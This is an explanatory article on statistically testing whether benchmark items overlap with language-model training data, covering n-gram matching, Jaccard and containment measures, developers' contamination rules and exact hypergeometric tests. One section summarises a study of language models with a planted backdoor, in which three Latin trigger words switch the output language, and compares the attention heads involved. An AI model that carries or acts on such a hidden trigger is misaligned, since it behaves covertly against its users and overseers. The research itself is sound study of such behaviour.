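# Testing whether train-test overlap in AI evaluation sets exceeds chance

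## What overlap between training and test data is, and how it is counted

A language model learns from a very large body of text, called its training corpus. Developers then use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, to measure what the model can do. If the corpus contained the questions and their answers, a high score may reflect memory and so be a poor guide to how the model would do on new questions of the same kind. Train-test overlap is the extent to which the text of a test set also appears in a model's training data, whatever the cause.

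Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, trace overlap to a change in who chooses the data. One designer generally used to choose both the training set and the test set, and could keep them separate. Today a developer gathers training text from the web and often keeps it private, while somebody else writes and publishes the test. Test items can then enter the training data in several ways. Web crawlers collect them from public repositories where benchmark authors post them. Some benchmarks use text that was already public, such as the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Developers may also store the questions that evaluators send to a model and train later models on them. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, in *K2-Horizon* (2026), adds a newer route, synthetic training text that a model wrote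 from benchmark problems.

Overlap can have a large effect on a score. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from the contest site Codeforces that dated from before 2021, and none of the more recent ones. The sample is small, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to ability. Newer benchmarks have the same problem. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the benchmark, a set of software-engineering tasks it had published in August 2024, "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different one.

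### Overlap and contamination

Contamination is overlap that arises because a test item, or a version of it, was in the training data. Texts can also overlap because people reuse stock phrases, or because a test author and a web page both quote the same encyclopedia. Zhang and colleagues avoid the word "contamination" partly because they think overlap is not necessarily bad, and that knowing about it mainly helps readers put a score in context.

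*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples of four corpora for items from twelve benchmarks, counting any shared run of thirteen words as a match. Three benchmarks (BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU) stood out, with their highest match rates in a corpus of educational web pages. On inspection, the matches were in the encyclopedia-like passages that accompany the questions, and the answers had not leaked. The overlap was probably well beyond what chance would produce. Whether it counts as contamination depends on whether a background passage is considered part of the test item, which is a matter of definition.

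Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, find contamination easy to grasp intuitively but "surprisingly difficult" to pin down for a given item. Anyone counting overlap must decide whether the whole item has to appear in the corpus word for word or whether a part is enough, and if so, how large a part. They usually do this by setting a threshold.

### How many developers report it

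Measuring overlap directly requires the training corpus, so outsiders depend on what developers disclose. Some methods work from a model's outputs alone, but Zhang and colleagues judge them quite limited at present. They therefore surveyed the flagship models of 30 developers, considering only models with results released before 1 September 2024, and found adequate public information on overlap for nine. Four of these had open training data that anyone could search (Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2). For the other five (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence), the developer had published either overlap figures or an account of how it filtered the data. The remaining 21 models had benchmark scores but no adequate overlap information, although the paper's prose gives the number as 23. To count as adequate, published information needed only some meaningful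 figure and a clear method, and Zhang and colleagues did not judge whether the method was good. Three of the nine developers supplied the decisive details only after the researchers wrote to them.

In a newer survey, *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families, with a search that closed on 29 August 2026. None of the 41 met their criterion for reporting train-test overlap, which comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring of AI developers' disclosures. This criterion is stricter than the earlier survey's because it requires developers to report overlap for every capability evaluation whose results they publish. Llama 3.1 passes in the earlier survey but fails in this one because Meta left out the figures for some of its benchmarks. Releases with open training data also pass only in the earlier survey.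 The two counts are therefore no evidence that reporting declined between 2024 and 2026. Islam and Zaman also chose only models with downloadable weights, so their result does not cover the leading closed models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores the major companies, lists the reporting of train-test overlap among the areas that still pose challenges.

### Counting shared n-grams

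Nearly all published methods compare short strings. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The phrase "plastic bags floating in the ocean" has six words and four 3-grams: "plastic bags floating", "bags floating in", "floating in the" and "in the ocean". In general, a text of L words has L − n + 1 n-grams. Most methods then ignore the order of the n-grams and treat each text as a set, recording only whether each n-gram is present.

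That phrase is the correct answer to a question about pollutants in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark. In *Koala*, Vu, He and colleagues (2023) looked it up in their index of the public part of the training data of OPT, an early large language model. The table gives their counts for one component of that data, a web crawl called Pile-CC.

| n | Rarest n-gram in the phrase | Count | Commonest n-gram in the phrase | Count |
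|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floating | 303,836 | the | 1,056,004,732 |
| 2 | bags floating | 77 | in the | 91,136,626 |
| 3 | bags floating in | 27 | in the ocean | 44,233 |
| 4 | plastic bags floating in | 16 | floating in the ocean | 580 |
| 5 | bags floating in the ocean | 4 | plastic bags floating in the | 13 |
| 6 | plastic bags floating in the ocean | 4 | (the same) | 4 |

Single words match everywhere, so their counts give no information about leaks. The counts fall sharply as n grows, which is the reason for using long n-grams. Yet even the complete answer occurs four times, and that count would be the same whether somebody had posted the benchmark online or four people had written about litter at sea.

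An item's frequency is how often a particular word or n-gram occurs in text generally. The table also shows how unequal these frequencies are. Among the 3-grams in this short phrase, "in the ocean" is about 1,600 times as common as "bags floating in".

### Chance, error rates and power

Suppose the training text contains the invented sentence "she saw bottles floating in the ocean". It has five 3-grams and shares two of them with the test phrase. We can't tell whether that is more than chance until we specify a null model, which is a random process that determines how much overlap to expect when there is no contamination. The null hypothesis is the claim that this process produced the data.

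Under a deliberately crude null model, each of the four test 3-grams appears in an unrelated sentence with probability 0.1, independently of the others. This probability is far too high for real sentences, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The number of matches follows a binomial distribution. The probability of no match is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and of exactly one match 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.292, which leaves 0.052 for two or more. The observed overlap is two 3-grams, so its p-value is 0.052, the probability under the null model of an overlap at least that large. It is not the probability that the item is clean. By the usual convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this overlap falls just short of significance.

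Any fixed threshold on the number of matches involves a trade-off between flagging clean items and missing leaked ones. Under the same null model, a rule that flags every item with two or more matches has a false positive rate of 5.2%, meaning that it flags 5.2% of clean items. Requiring three matches cuts this to 0.4% but also reduces power, the probability that the rule catches an item that did leak. If a leaked item was edited before it entered the corpus, so that each 3-gram survived with probability 0.6, the two-match rule catches it 82% of the time and the three-match rule only 48%.

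The crude model is close to the independence null, which statisticians use to compare sets in general. In this null model, every element enters each set independently, with one probability per set. Applying it requires knowing the margins and the universe. The margins are the sizes of the two sets (here four and five), which a test may hold fixed or treat as random. The universe is the full list of elements that could have appeared in either set, including those that appear in neither. For text, nobody can write out this list, because it would have to include every 3-gram that a writer might have produced. The model's other assumptions are also doubtful for text. A single probability per set does not fit items whose frequencies differ by a factor of 1,600, and "floating in the" and "in the ocean" are unlikely to occur independently because they share two words.

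One way to rely less on such assumptions is to measure innocent overlap on control text, which is comparable to the benchmark but cannot have been in the training corpus. Another option is the bootstrap, which resamples observed data with replacement to approximate the distribution of a statistic.

### The Jaccard coefficient and containment

A raw count of shared n-grams depends on how long the texts are, so most measures divide it by something. The Jaccard coefficient of two sets A and B, also known as the Tanimoto coefficient when the data are binary, divides the size of their intersection by the size of their union:

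J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The test phrase and the invented sentence share two 3-grams and have 4 + 5 − 2 = 7 between them, which gives J = 2/7, or about 0.29. Containment divides by the size of one set only. For a test item A and a corpus B it is the share of the item's n-grams that also occur in the corpus:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

In the example, C = 2/4 = 0.5. Swapping the two texts can change containment but not the Jaccard coefficient, which is symmetric.

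The literature on benchmarks does not keep the terms "Jaccard" and "containment" distinct. Zhang and colleagues define three measures for a test item and illustrate them with a twelve-word sentence that has ten 3-grams, three of which occur in the training data. Binary overlap is 1, because at least one n-gram matches. Token overlap is 7/12, because the three matching 3-grams cover seven of the twelve words. "Jaccard overlap" is 3/10, but this is actually containment, because the denominator counts only the n-grams in the test item. They apply the same label to the methods used for Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, so readers have to check the formula before applying any theorem about the Jaccard coefficient.

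The difference between containment and the true Jaccard coefficient matters here because a training corpus is vastly larger than a test item. Suppose an item has 100 distinct n-grams, and a corpus that includes the entire item has a trillion. Containment is 1, its maximum, but the Jaccard coefficient is 100 divided by 10¹², or one in ten billion. That is the highest value possible for sets of these sizes, because the coefficient can never exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. If the developer adds enough unrelated text to double the number of distinct n-grams in the corpus, the coefficient halves, even though the item is as exposed as before.

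The true Jaccard coefficient, J, would also rank items badly. The corpus is so large that its union with any item is practically the corpus itself, so J is roughly proportional to the number of shared n-grams. A short question with 20 n-grams, all in the corpus, would score lower than a long passage with 1,000 n-grams, of which only 50 stock phrases are in the corpus. Containment is 100% for the question and 5% for the passage.

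A significance test on a single item gives the same p-value for containment (C) and the Jaccard coefficient (J) if it holds the two margins fixed. If a and b are the margins and k is the number of shared n-grams, then C = k/a and J = k/(a + b − k). With a and b fixed, both measures depend only on k and increase with it, so an overlap is equally extreme on either one. Theory developed for the Jaccard coefficient can therefore carry over to containment, provided that the margins are fixed and the null model suits the data.

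True Jaccard coefficients are used in preparing training data to find near-duplicate documents, where the two sets are of comparable size. Vu and colleagues removed documents whose sets of single words had a Jaccard coefficient above 0.95, and computed a separate "k-gram hit ratio" for test items, which is containment with an optional minimum frequency. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses different measures for the two tasks. It drops any training document that shares at least one 13-gram with a test item, and counts two training documents as duplicates when the Jaccard coefficient of their 5-grams reaches 0.8.

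### The rules developers use

Developers have screened for shared n-grams since GPT-3, but almost every developer who has reported a method since then has reported a different one. The table draws on accounts by Zhang and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues. Singh and colleagues also compared several such methods by their effect on scores.

| Model | Strings compared | When a test item counts as overlapping |
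|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 13-grams when filtering the corpus; 8- to 13-grams, depending on the benchmark, in the later analysis | One shared n-gram is enough |
| PaLM (2022) | 8-grams | More than 70% of the item's 8-grams occur in the corpus |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 50-character strings, after removal of spaces and symbols | Any one of three randomly chosen strings occurs in the corpus |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Runs of more than 10 tokens, with up to four mismatched tokens allowed | The score is the share of the item's tokens inside such runs |

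These rules can classify the same item differently. Suppose a 60-word question opens with a 14-word stock formula, like those that law-school admission tests reuse, and only the formula occurs in the corpus. The formula contains two 13-grams, so the GPT-3 rule flags the question. It contains seven of the question's 53 8-grams, or 13%, so the question is clean under the PaLM rule. If each word is treated as one token, Llama 2's method counts 14 of the 60 tokens as overlapping, or about 23%, which is below the 80% at which Zhang and colleagues, following Llama 2, label an item "dirty".

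Sampling introduces a different kind of error. If a long item shares one continuous quarter of its text with the corpus, each of the three random strings in GPT-4's check has roughly a three in four chance of falling outside that quarter, and all three miss it about 42% of the time.

Measured overlap also depends on whether one counts matching tokens or matching n-grams. Singh and colleagues point out that a matching run of eight tokens contains one 8-gram, while a run of nine contains two. Counting 8-grams therefore gives the longer run twice the weight of the shorter one, while counting tokens gives it only an eighth more.

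Recent reports still use different rules. Some use the plain 13-gram rule. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, removed synthetic textbooks that had 13-gram overlap with benchmark tests, and Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, slid a 13-gram window over their training tasks and found no overlap with the benchmark. For the *K2-Horizon* models, whose main corpus has 22 trillion tokens, the K2 Team looked for a shared 8-gram, extended each match token by token, and scored the result so that rare n-grams counted for more than common ones and short items had to match more closely than long ones. They removed training documents that scored 0.85 or higher. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) measures verbatim overlap by containment, computed on 8-grams and 13-grams of words. If containment reaches 0.5, or if a separate measure of similarity in meaning reaches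 0.75, the pair goes to another language model, which judges whether the training text reveals the test item. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a report on a system that proves theorems in the formal language Lean, requires an exact match of the whole statement. For an automatic match, the statement must also have at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. By this and similar criteria, the developers found 29 of their 2,137 evaluation problems in the training data.

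All of these rules are thresholds, and none has a stated null model. The developers plainly know that innocent matches occur. *daVinci-Prover* sets a minimum length to avoid false positives from short or generic statements. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on medical language models, uses a shared 8-gram only to nominate a candidate, then aligns the two texts to weed out "incidental n-gram overlaps". According to Zhang and colleagues, Apple exempted any n-gram that reached a "common-usage" threshold of 1,000. These measures must lower the false positive rate, but nobody can say by how much, because no one has specified how often a clean item would cross the threshold. For Llama 3.1, Meta set the threshold separately for each benchmark, at the value with the largest significant gain in the model's score. This is the only statistical criterion among the better-known rules, and it concerns the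 significance of the score gain rather than of the overlap.

The closer a match is, the less plausible chance is as an explanation. The K2 Team removed 197,149 matches between training documents and benchmark items, about 85% of them with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and its successor MMLU-Pro. About 172,000 of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, and the team describes most of the total as near-exact copies. Chance is not a serious explanation for a near-exact copy of a long question. It is more plausible for the roughly 25,000 matches that scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and for an unreported number just below the cut-off that stayed in the corpus. To assess these weaker matches, one would want to know how many a corpus of the same size would contain if no test item had leaked into it.

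## The exact test: how much two sets overlap if they are independent

To estimate how many matches a clean corpus would contain, we need a null model we can calculate with. The simplest is the independence null, which assumes that the two sets are independent. Much of the theory that applies it to the Jaccard coefficient, J, comes from ecology, where the sets are usually the places that two species inhabit and the universe is the list of places surveyed. Ecologists want to know whether two species share more places than they would if their locations were independent. For text, the sets could be the n-grams of a test item and those of a training document. The arithmetic is the same, and it is easiest to follow with sets small enough to count by hand.

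### When every element has probability one half

Early work assumed that each element is present in each set with probability 1/2. An element is then equally likely to be in both sets, only the first, only the second, or neither. The Jaccard coefficient, J, excludes elements in neither set, and only one of the three remaining cases is an overlap. Each element of the union is therefore in the intersection with probability 1/3, so the expected value of J is 1/3. If the union has n elements, the size of the intersection follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability 1/3.

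This makes the test very convenient, because the critical values depend only on the size of the union and can be looked up in *Tables of significant values of Jaccard's index of similarity* (Real, 1999). But the test relies on an assumption that Mainali, Bewick and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets*, call "clearly non-biological". Under this assumption, two species can appear to attract each other merely because both are common, or to avoid each other merely because both are rare. Of the 41 publications they reviewed that cite the standard account of this null model, ten had used a faulty null model to judge significance. The assumption is even worse for text, since hardly any n-gram longer than a word or two occurs in half of all documents.

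### A separate probability for each set

In *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) let the two sets have different probabilities. Each of the m elements in the universe enters the first set with probability p and the second with probability q, independently of everything else. The four possible outcomes for an element (in both sets, only the first, only the second, or neither) are then no longer equally likely.

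| Where the element is | Number of such elements | Probability for one element |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets | N₁ | pq |
| First set only | N₂ | p(1 − q) |
| Second set only | N₃ | (1 − p)q |
| Neither set | N₄ | (1 − p)(1 − q) |

Together the four counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. In terms of these counts, J = N₁/(N₁ + N₂ + N₃), and its expected value under independence is

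E(J) = pq / (p + q − pq)

An element is in the union with probability p + q − pq and in the intersection with probability pq. An element known to be in the union is therefore also in the intersection with probability pq/(p + q − pq), which is the right-hand side of the formula. We call this probability θ. In a union of u elements, we expect uθ shared ones, so the expected value of J is uθ/u = θ. This doesn't depend on u, so averaging over all possible sizes of the union also gives θ. If both sets are empty, J would be 0/0. Chung and colleagues define J as θ in that case, so the formula holds exactly.

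With p = q = 0.5 the formula gives 1/3, so the early model is a special case. With p = q = 0.1 it gives 1/19, or about 0.05. This difference can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two sets have 30 elements in their union and share five of them, so that J = 0.17. Under the one-half model we would expect ten shared elements, and the probability of five or fewer is 0.035, so the overlap is significantly small. If each set in fact contains one element in ten, we would expect only 1.6 shared elements, and the probability of five or more is 0.019, so the same overlap is significantly large.

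Chung and colleagues therefore use the centred coefficient, J − θ, which is positive when the sets overlap more than independence predicts and negative when they overlap less. They applied it to 53 bird species on 28 islands of Vanuatu. Over the 1,378 pairs of species, raw J had a correlation of 0.43 with how widespread the birds were, so it partly measured how common they were. Centring reduces that dependence.

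The p-value is the total multinomial probability of all configurations (N₁, N₂, N₃, N₄) whose centred coefficient is at least as far from zero as the observed one. The number of configurations grows from 286 for a universe of 10 elements to about 21 million for a universe of 500, which is why approximations were also developed.

In practice p and q are unknown, and the obvious estimates are a/m and b/m, where a and b are the sizes of the two observed sets. Chung and colleagues estimate p and q separately for each configuration, and warn against centring every configuration on the single value of θ given by the observed sets. That value comes from the same data as the test, so it lies too close to the observed J and makes the test conservative, meaning that it rejects a true null hypothesis less often than its stated level. For example, a configuration in a universe of 10 might have two elements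 in both sets, one in the first only and three in the second only. Its sets have three and five elements, so the estimates are 0.3 and 0.5, the expected value is 0.15/0.65 = 0.23, and the centred coefficient is 2/6 − 0.23 = 0.10.

This removes one source of bias, but the probability of each configuration still depends on p and q, which must again be estimated unless they are known from another source. The test is exact in that it includes every configuration, but not in the stronger sense of guaranteeing its error rate for all true values of p and q.

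### Holding the sizes of the sets fixed

The two unknown probabilities disappear if we treat the margins, a and b, as given. Leave the first set as it is, and draw the second at random so that every possible set of b elements is equally likely. There are (m choose b) such sets. To share exactly x elements with the first set, the second must take x of its a elements and the remaining b − x from the m − a elements outside it. The size of the intersection, X, therefore has the probabilities

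P(X = x) = (a choose x) × (m − a choose b − x) / (m choose b)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which is much older than the Jaccard coefficient. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Christiaan Huygens, who knew it in 1657 from games of chance. It is also the basis of Fisher's exact test, the standard small-sample test for association in a two-by-two table. Ecologists adopted it late. Joseph Veech built a model of species co-occurrence by counting combinations, and Texas State University's *Probabilistic model of species co-occurrence* describes the model as "essentially equivalent to Fisher's exact test".

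Mainali and colleagues prove that only one of the two sets has to be random, and that the other may have come about "in any way whatever". The result therefore holds however repetitive or unevenly composed a corpus is, provided that the test item's n-grams are a random draw from the universe in which every n-gram had the same chance. This condition is hard to meet because n-gram frequencies are so unequal.

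When the margins are fixed, J = X/(a + b − X) rises with X, so testing J is equivalent to testing X.

If two sets of four elements, drawn from a universe of 10, share three elements, their union has five elements and J = 3/5 = 0.6, which looks like a strong resemblance. With the first set fixed, there are (10 choose 4) = 210 possible second sets. Of these, 4 × 6 = 24 share exactly three elements with the first, because there are 4 ways to choose three of its four elements and 6 ways to choose one of the six others. The table gives the number of possible second sets for each intersection size.

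| Shared elements | J | Ways out of 210 | Probability | P-value (this overlap or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.071 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 80 | 0.381 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 90 | 0.429 | 0.548 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 24 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Three or four shared elements can arise in 24 + 1 = 25 ways, so the p-value is 25/210, or about 0.12. Two unrelated sets of this size would overlap at least this much about one time in eight, so the result is not significant. The five elements that belong to neither set don't affect J, but they do affect the p-value. If there were fifteen of them, the p-value would fall to 0.013.

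When sets are small, even the largest possible overlap may not be statistically significant. *cooccur* (Griffith, Veech and Marsh, 2016) describes a program that applies the hypergeometric test to every pair of species in a survey, and illustrates it with finches on 17 Galápagos islands. One species lives on 14 of the islands, and another lives on ten of those 14. This is the largest overlap possible given how many islands each species occupies, but the p-value is still 0.051, so the test could not have found an association between them at the 5% level.

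### Whether the margins should be fixed

The two approaches have led to contradictory statements about the hypergeometric test of Griffith and colleagues. Chung and colleagues ran the test on simulated pairs of independent sets in a universe of 200, with p = q = 0.5. P-values should be uniformly distributed when the null hypothesis is true, but Chung and colleagues report a substantial deviation and conclude that the method may give inaccurate estimates. Mainali and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, say that the same method has the correct mathematical form and write that "there is only one correct answer for the null distribution".

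That last claim rests on four assumptions: every element is equally likely to be chosen, the two sets are independent, the observations are free of error, and the universe and both margins are fixed. Under these assumptions, the derivation above gives the only possible answer. Chung and colleagues instead assume random margins. In their model, each element has its own probability of being in a set, so the set's size varies from one draw to the next. Simulations cannot settle which assumption is right, because each side builds its own assumption into them. Mainali and colleagues reported in 2017 that 100,000 simulated trials closely matched the hypergeometric distribution, but those trials held the margins fixed.

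Statisticians debated this long before ecologists did. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, classify tables by how many margins the study design fixes. The natural model is the multinomial if the design fixes no margins, a pair of binomials if it fixes one, and the hypergeometric if it fixes both.

Despite the dispute, the models are closely related. In the multinomial model, the factors containing p and q are the same for all configurations with the same set sizes. If we compare only those configurations, the factors cancel, leaving the hypergeometric distribution. The test of Chung and colleagues therefore averages hypergeometric calculations over all the sizes the two sets might have had.

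The worked example shows how much the averaging matters. The estimates are p = q = 0.4, the expected J is 0.16/0.64 = 0.25, and the centred coefficient is 0.35. Independent sets of four and four reach 0.35 or more 11.9% of the time, as in the table. Sets of four and five reach it only 2.4% of the time, sets of five and five 0.4%, and sets of two and four never. Weighting every pair of sizes by its probability and summing gives a p-value of 0.033. The early one-half model gives a third result for the same two sets.

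| Null model | What it holds fixed | P-value for two sets of four sharing three, universe of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every element has probability one half | The size of the union | 0.21 |
| Separate p and q (Chung and colleagues) | The universe | 0.033 |
| Hypergeometric | The universe and both set sizes | 0.119 |

At the 5% level, this overlap is significant if the margins are random but not if they are fixed. The lower p-value depends heavily on pairs of sets that nobody observed. With random margins, testing J is also no longer equivalent to testing X. Two sets of five that share four elements have a larger intersection than our pair and a larger J (0.67), but their expected J is larger too. Their centred coefficient is only 0.33, so the test of Chung and colleagues counts them as less extreme than our pair.

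Fixed margins are the better choice for testing contamination. The test item and the training document both exist before anyone compares them, so their lengths are already set. We want to know how much two texts of these lengths would overlap by chance, and whether the item could have been longer is irrelevant to that. Real also published tables for fixed set sizes and recommended them where the sizes necessarily differ, as with the species on a large island and a small one. The difference in size between a test item and a corpus is far larger.

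Fixing the margins discards little information about whether the sets are associated, although this loss is the usual objection to it. Choi and colleagues examined tables with equal and unequal groups, small and large, and found that the margins contain almost no information about association when the groups are equal and only slightly more when they are unequal. Similarly, a document's length gives almost no information about whether someone pasted a benchmark question into it.

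### Why the p-values cannot be uniform

If the null hypothesis is true and the test statistic is continuous, the p-value is uniformly distributed, which means it falls below 0.05 in 5% of cases, below 0.2 in 20% of cases, and so on for every level. But the size of an intersection is always a whole number, so the p-value can take only a few values and cannot be exactly uniform.

Habiger and Rudra (2026), in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*, illustrate this with five trials that each succeed with probability one half. Five successes have a p-value of 0.031, and the next smallest possible p-value is 0.188, for four or more. A test at the 10% level can therefore reject only after five successes, so its actual false positive rate is 3.1%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the general property: the p-value of a discrete statistic is "strictly stochastically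 larger" than a uniform variable. When the null hypothesis is true, the p-value falls at or below any given level no more often than that level allows, and for some levels less often. In the worked example, the only possible p-values are the five in the last column of the table. A test at the 5% level rejects only if the two sets are identical, which has a probability of 1 in 210 when they are independent, so its false positive rate is about 0.5%.

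Fixing the margins makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer possible outcomes. Choi and colleagues consider a trial with two groups of ten patients, which has 121 possible outcomes, but only seven once the total number of successes is fixed at six. Likewise, the multinomial model has 286 configurations for two sets in a universe of 10 items, but fixing both sets at four items leaves only five possible intersection sizes.

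Even in the simulation by Chung and colleagues, which has a universe of 200, the p-values are far from continuous. For two sets of 100, the most likely intersection is 50, with a probability of about 11%, so the p-value jumps from about 0.44 to 0.56 between one intersection size and the next. Under the null hypothesis, the p-value averages about 0.54, compared with 0.5 for a uniform variable, and a test at the 5% level rejects only about 3% of the time. The p-values should therefore depart visibly from a uniform distribution. The way they are reported adds to the departure. The program by Griffith and colleagues prints one p-value for each direction, and both include the probability of the observed count. For two finch species that live on 14 and 13 of the 17 islands and share 11, the p-values are 0.88 and 0.58. They add up to 1.46 because both include the observed count's probability of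 0.46.

The departure from uniformity can only make the test conservative. For any given pair of set sizes, the hypergeometric test rejects a true null hypothesis with probability no greater than its stated level. This therefore also holds when the sizes vary at random, as they did in the simulation. Chung and colleagues are right that the p-values are not uniform, but this does not produce extra false alarms. It reduces the test's power, so a search for leaked test items will miss some that a less conservative test would flag.

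Two common methods reduce this loss. The mid-p-value counts only half the probability of the observed outcome, which in the worked example gives (1 + 12)/210 = 0.062. When the sets are independent, it averages exactly one half, but unlike the ordinary p-value, it doesn't guarantee the error rate. In the example, a test at the 7% level using mid-p-values would reject independence for three or more shared elements, which occur 11.9% of the time when the sets are independent. The randomized p-value instead counts a random share of the observed outcome's probability, so in the example it would fall anywhere between 0.005 and 0.119. It is exactly uniform when the sets are independent. But as Habiger and Rudra note, repeating the procedure gives a different value each time, and a developer could rerun the test until an awkward item passed.

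Choi and colleagues prefer to move away from p-values. For a single table, in which one treatment succeeded in 1 of 10 patients and the other in 5 of 10, they list p-values from 0.049 to 0.143, depending on the method. Yet the likelihood function, which measures how well each possible strength of association predicts the data, hardly changes when they fix the margins. On this view, the evidence in the worked example is the same whether the p-value is 0.033 or 0.119, and the p-values differ because of outcomes that did not happen.

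In most applications the problem fades as the sets grow, because each single outcome becomes less probable. With n-grams it can persist, because the expected number of chance matches can stay below one however long the texts are. For example, if an item has 100 n-grams and each has a 0.001 probability of occurring in an unrelated document, the p-value is 1 for no matches, 0.095 for one and 0.005 for two.

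### Why the test should be one-sided

Chung and colleagues use a two-sided test, which treats an overlap far above or far below expectation as evidence against independence. This suits ecology, where competing species may keep apart. A leaked test item can only add overlap, however, so an unusually small overlap is not evidence of a leak. It might even mean that the developer removed passages resembling the benchmark, as several do. A test for contamination should therefore count only outcomes with at least the observed overlap, which is how the hypergeometric p-values in the table are calculated.

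The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test affects power as well as interpretation. When the null distribution is roughly bell-shaped, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an overlap 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and a two-sided test requires 1.96. In very small examples, the two tests can give the same p-value. In the universe of 10, no configuration falls 0.35 or more below its expected value, so the one-sided and two-sided p-values are both 0.033.

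### A case where the universe is known

The hypergeometric test suits some questions about language models well. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had planted a backdoor during training, so that a sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German. They wanted to know whether this trigger works through the same attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) that control the output language in ordinary use. They ranked the heads by how strongly each affected the output, once for the trigger and once for ordinary text in the target language, and compared the top ten heads from each ranking.

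The conditions for the test are mostly met here. The universe is the set of heads in the model, which can be counted. Each set contains ten heads by design, so J = X/(20 − X), where X is the number of shared heads, and the test is one-sided. Across three model sizes, Lasnier and colleagues found values of J between 0.18 and 0.43, which correspond to three to six shared heads. The expected J under independence is below 0.01. For five shared heads, or a J of 0.33, they report a p-value of less than one in a million. That is very strong evidence against chance, although the old one-half model would have predicted the same J for unrelated sets.

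The test assumes that every head is equally likely to be in a top ten, which remains open to doubt. Lasnier and colleagues support this assumption with earlier work that found heads to be specialised almost uniformly, but in their own results for the middle-sized model, the heads that respond to the trigger are mostly in the upper third of the network. In a model with 1,000 heads, three shared heads have a p-value of about 0.00008 under this assumption. If only a third of those heads could reach a top ten, for reasons unconnected with the backdoor, the p-value would be about 0.002. The overlap would still be significant, but chance would produce it about 25 times as often as the simple test implies.

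## Approximating the null distribution: the normal formula, the bootstrap and the concentration algorithm

The exact test with random margins soon becomes slow because the number of configurations grows roughly with the cube of the universe's size. Chung and colleagues timed it at 41.5 seconds for one pair of sets in a universe of 500 elements, and at 1,000 elements it did not finish in a reasonable time. They developed three approximations: a formula based on the normal distribution, a bootstrap, and a search that they call the measure concentration algorithm. All three keep the independence null and change only how the p-value is calculated. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Similarity Between Binary Datasets using Jaccard/Tanimoto Coefficients*, distribute them with the exact test in jaccard, an R package first released in June 2018 and updated in February 2026.

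### The normal formula

In a large universe, the Jaccard coefficient J is approximately normally distributed around its expected value, θ. To turn an observed J into a p-value, we also need its variance, which has no simple exact formula because J is a ratio of two random counts. The delta method approximates the variance by treating the ratio as linear over the small range in which the counts usually vary.

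Let q₁ = pq be the probability that an element is in both sets, and q₂ = p + q − 2pq the probability that it is in exactly one. Then θ = q₁/(q₁ + q₂). In a universe of m elements, the observed shares of these two kinds of element have variances q₁(1 − q₁)/m and q₂(1 − q₂)/m. Their covariance is −q₁q₂/m, which is negative because an element of one kind can't also be of the other. J rises with the first share at the rate q₂/(q₁ + q₂)² and falls with the second at the rate q₁/(q₁ + q₂)². Combining these gives m times the variance of J, which we call σ²:

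σ² = [q₂²q₁(1 − q₁) + 2q₁²q₂² + q₁²q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ + q₂)⁴

The products of four factors in the numerator cancel, leaving q₁q₂(q₁ + q₂), so

σ² = q₁q₂ / (q₁ + q₂)³

Chung and colleagues start from the same covariances and slopes, but after a step labelled "after simplification" they print q₁q₂(1 − q₂)/(q₁ + q₂)³. The extra factor (1 − q₂) is an algebraic slip, as a shorter argument confirms. The union contains about m(q₁ + q₂) elements, each in the intersection with probability θ, so the variance of J is about θ(1 − θ) divided by the size of the union, which is the formula without the extra factor. The correct formula also predates Chung and colleagues' paper. *Distribution of Some Similarity Coefficients for Dyadic Binary Data* (Snijders, Dormaar and colleagues, 1990) gives it and credits two publications from 1981 and 1982.

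Deleting the factor does not fully repair the test, because the formula assumes that p and q are known. In practice the test subtracts an expected value calculated from the observed set sizes, a and b. When both sets happen to be large, J and this estimated expectation rise together, and part of the variation cancels. What remains is the variation in the intersection for given set sizes. The intersection has a variance of about m·p(1 − p)·q(1 − q), and each additional shared element raises J by about (p + q)/[m(p + q − pq)²]. Squaring the second quantity and multiplying by the first gives the variance of J, and multiplying that by m gives

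σ² = (p + q)² · p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) / (p + q − pq)⁴

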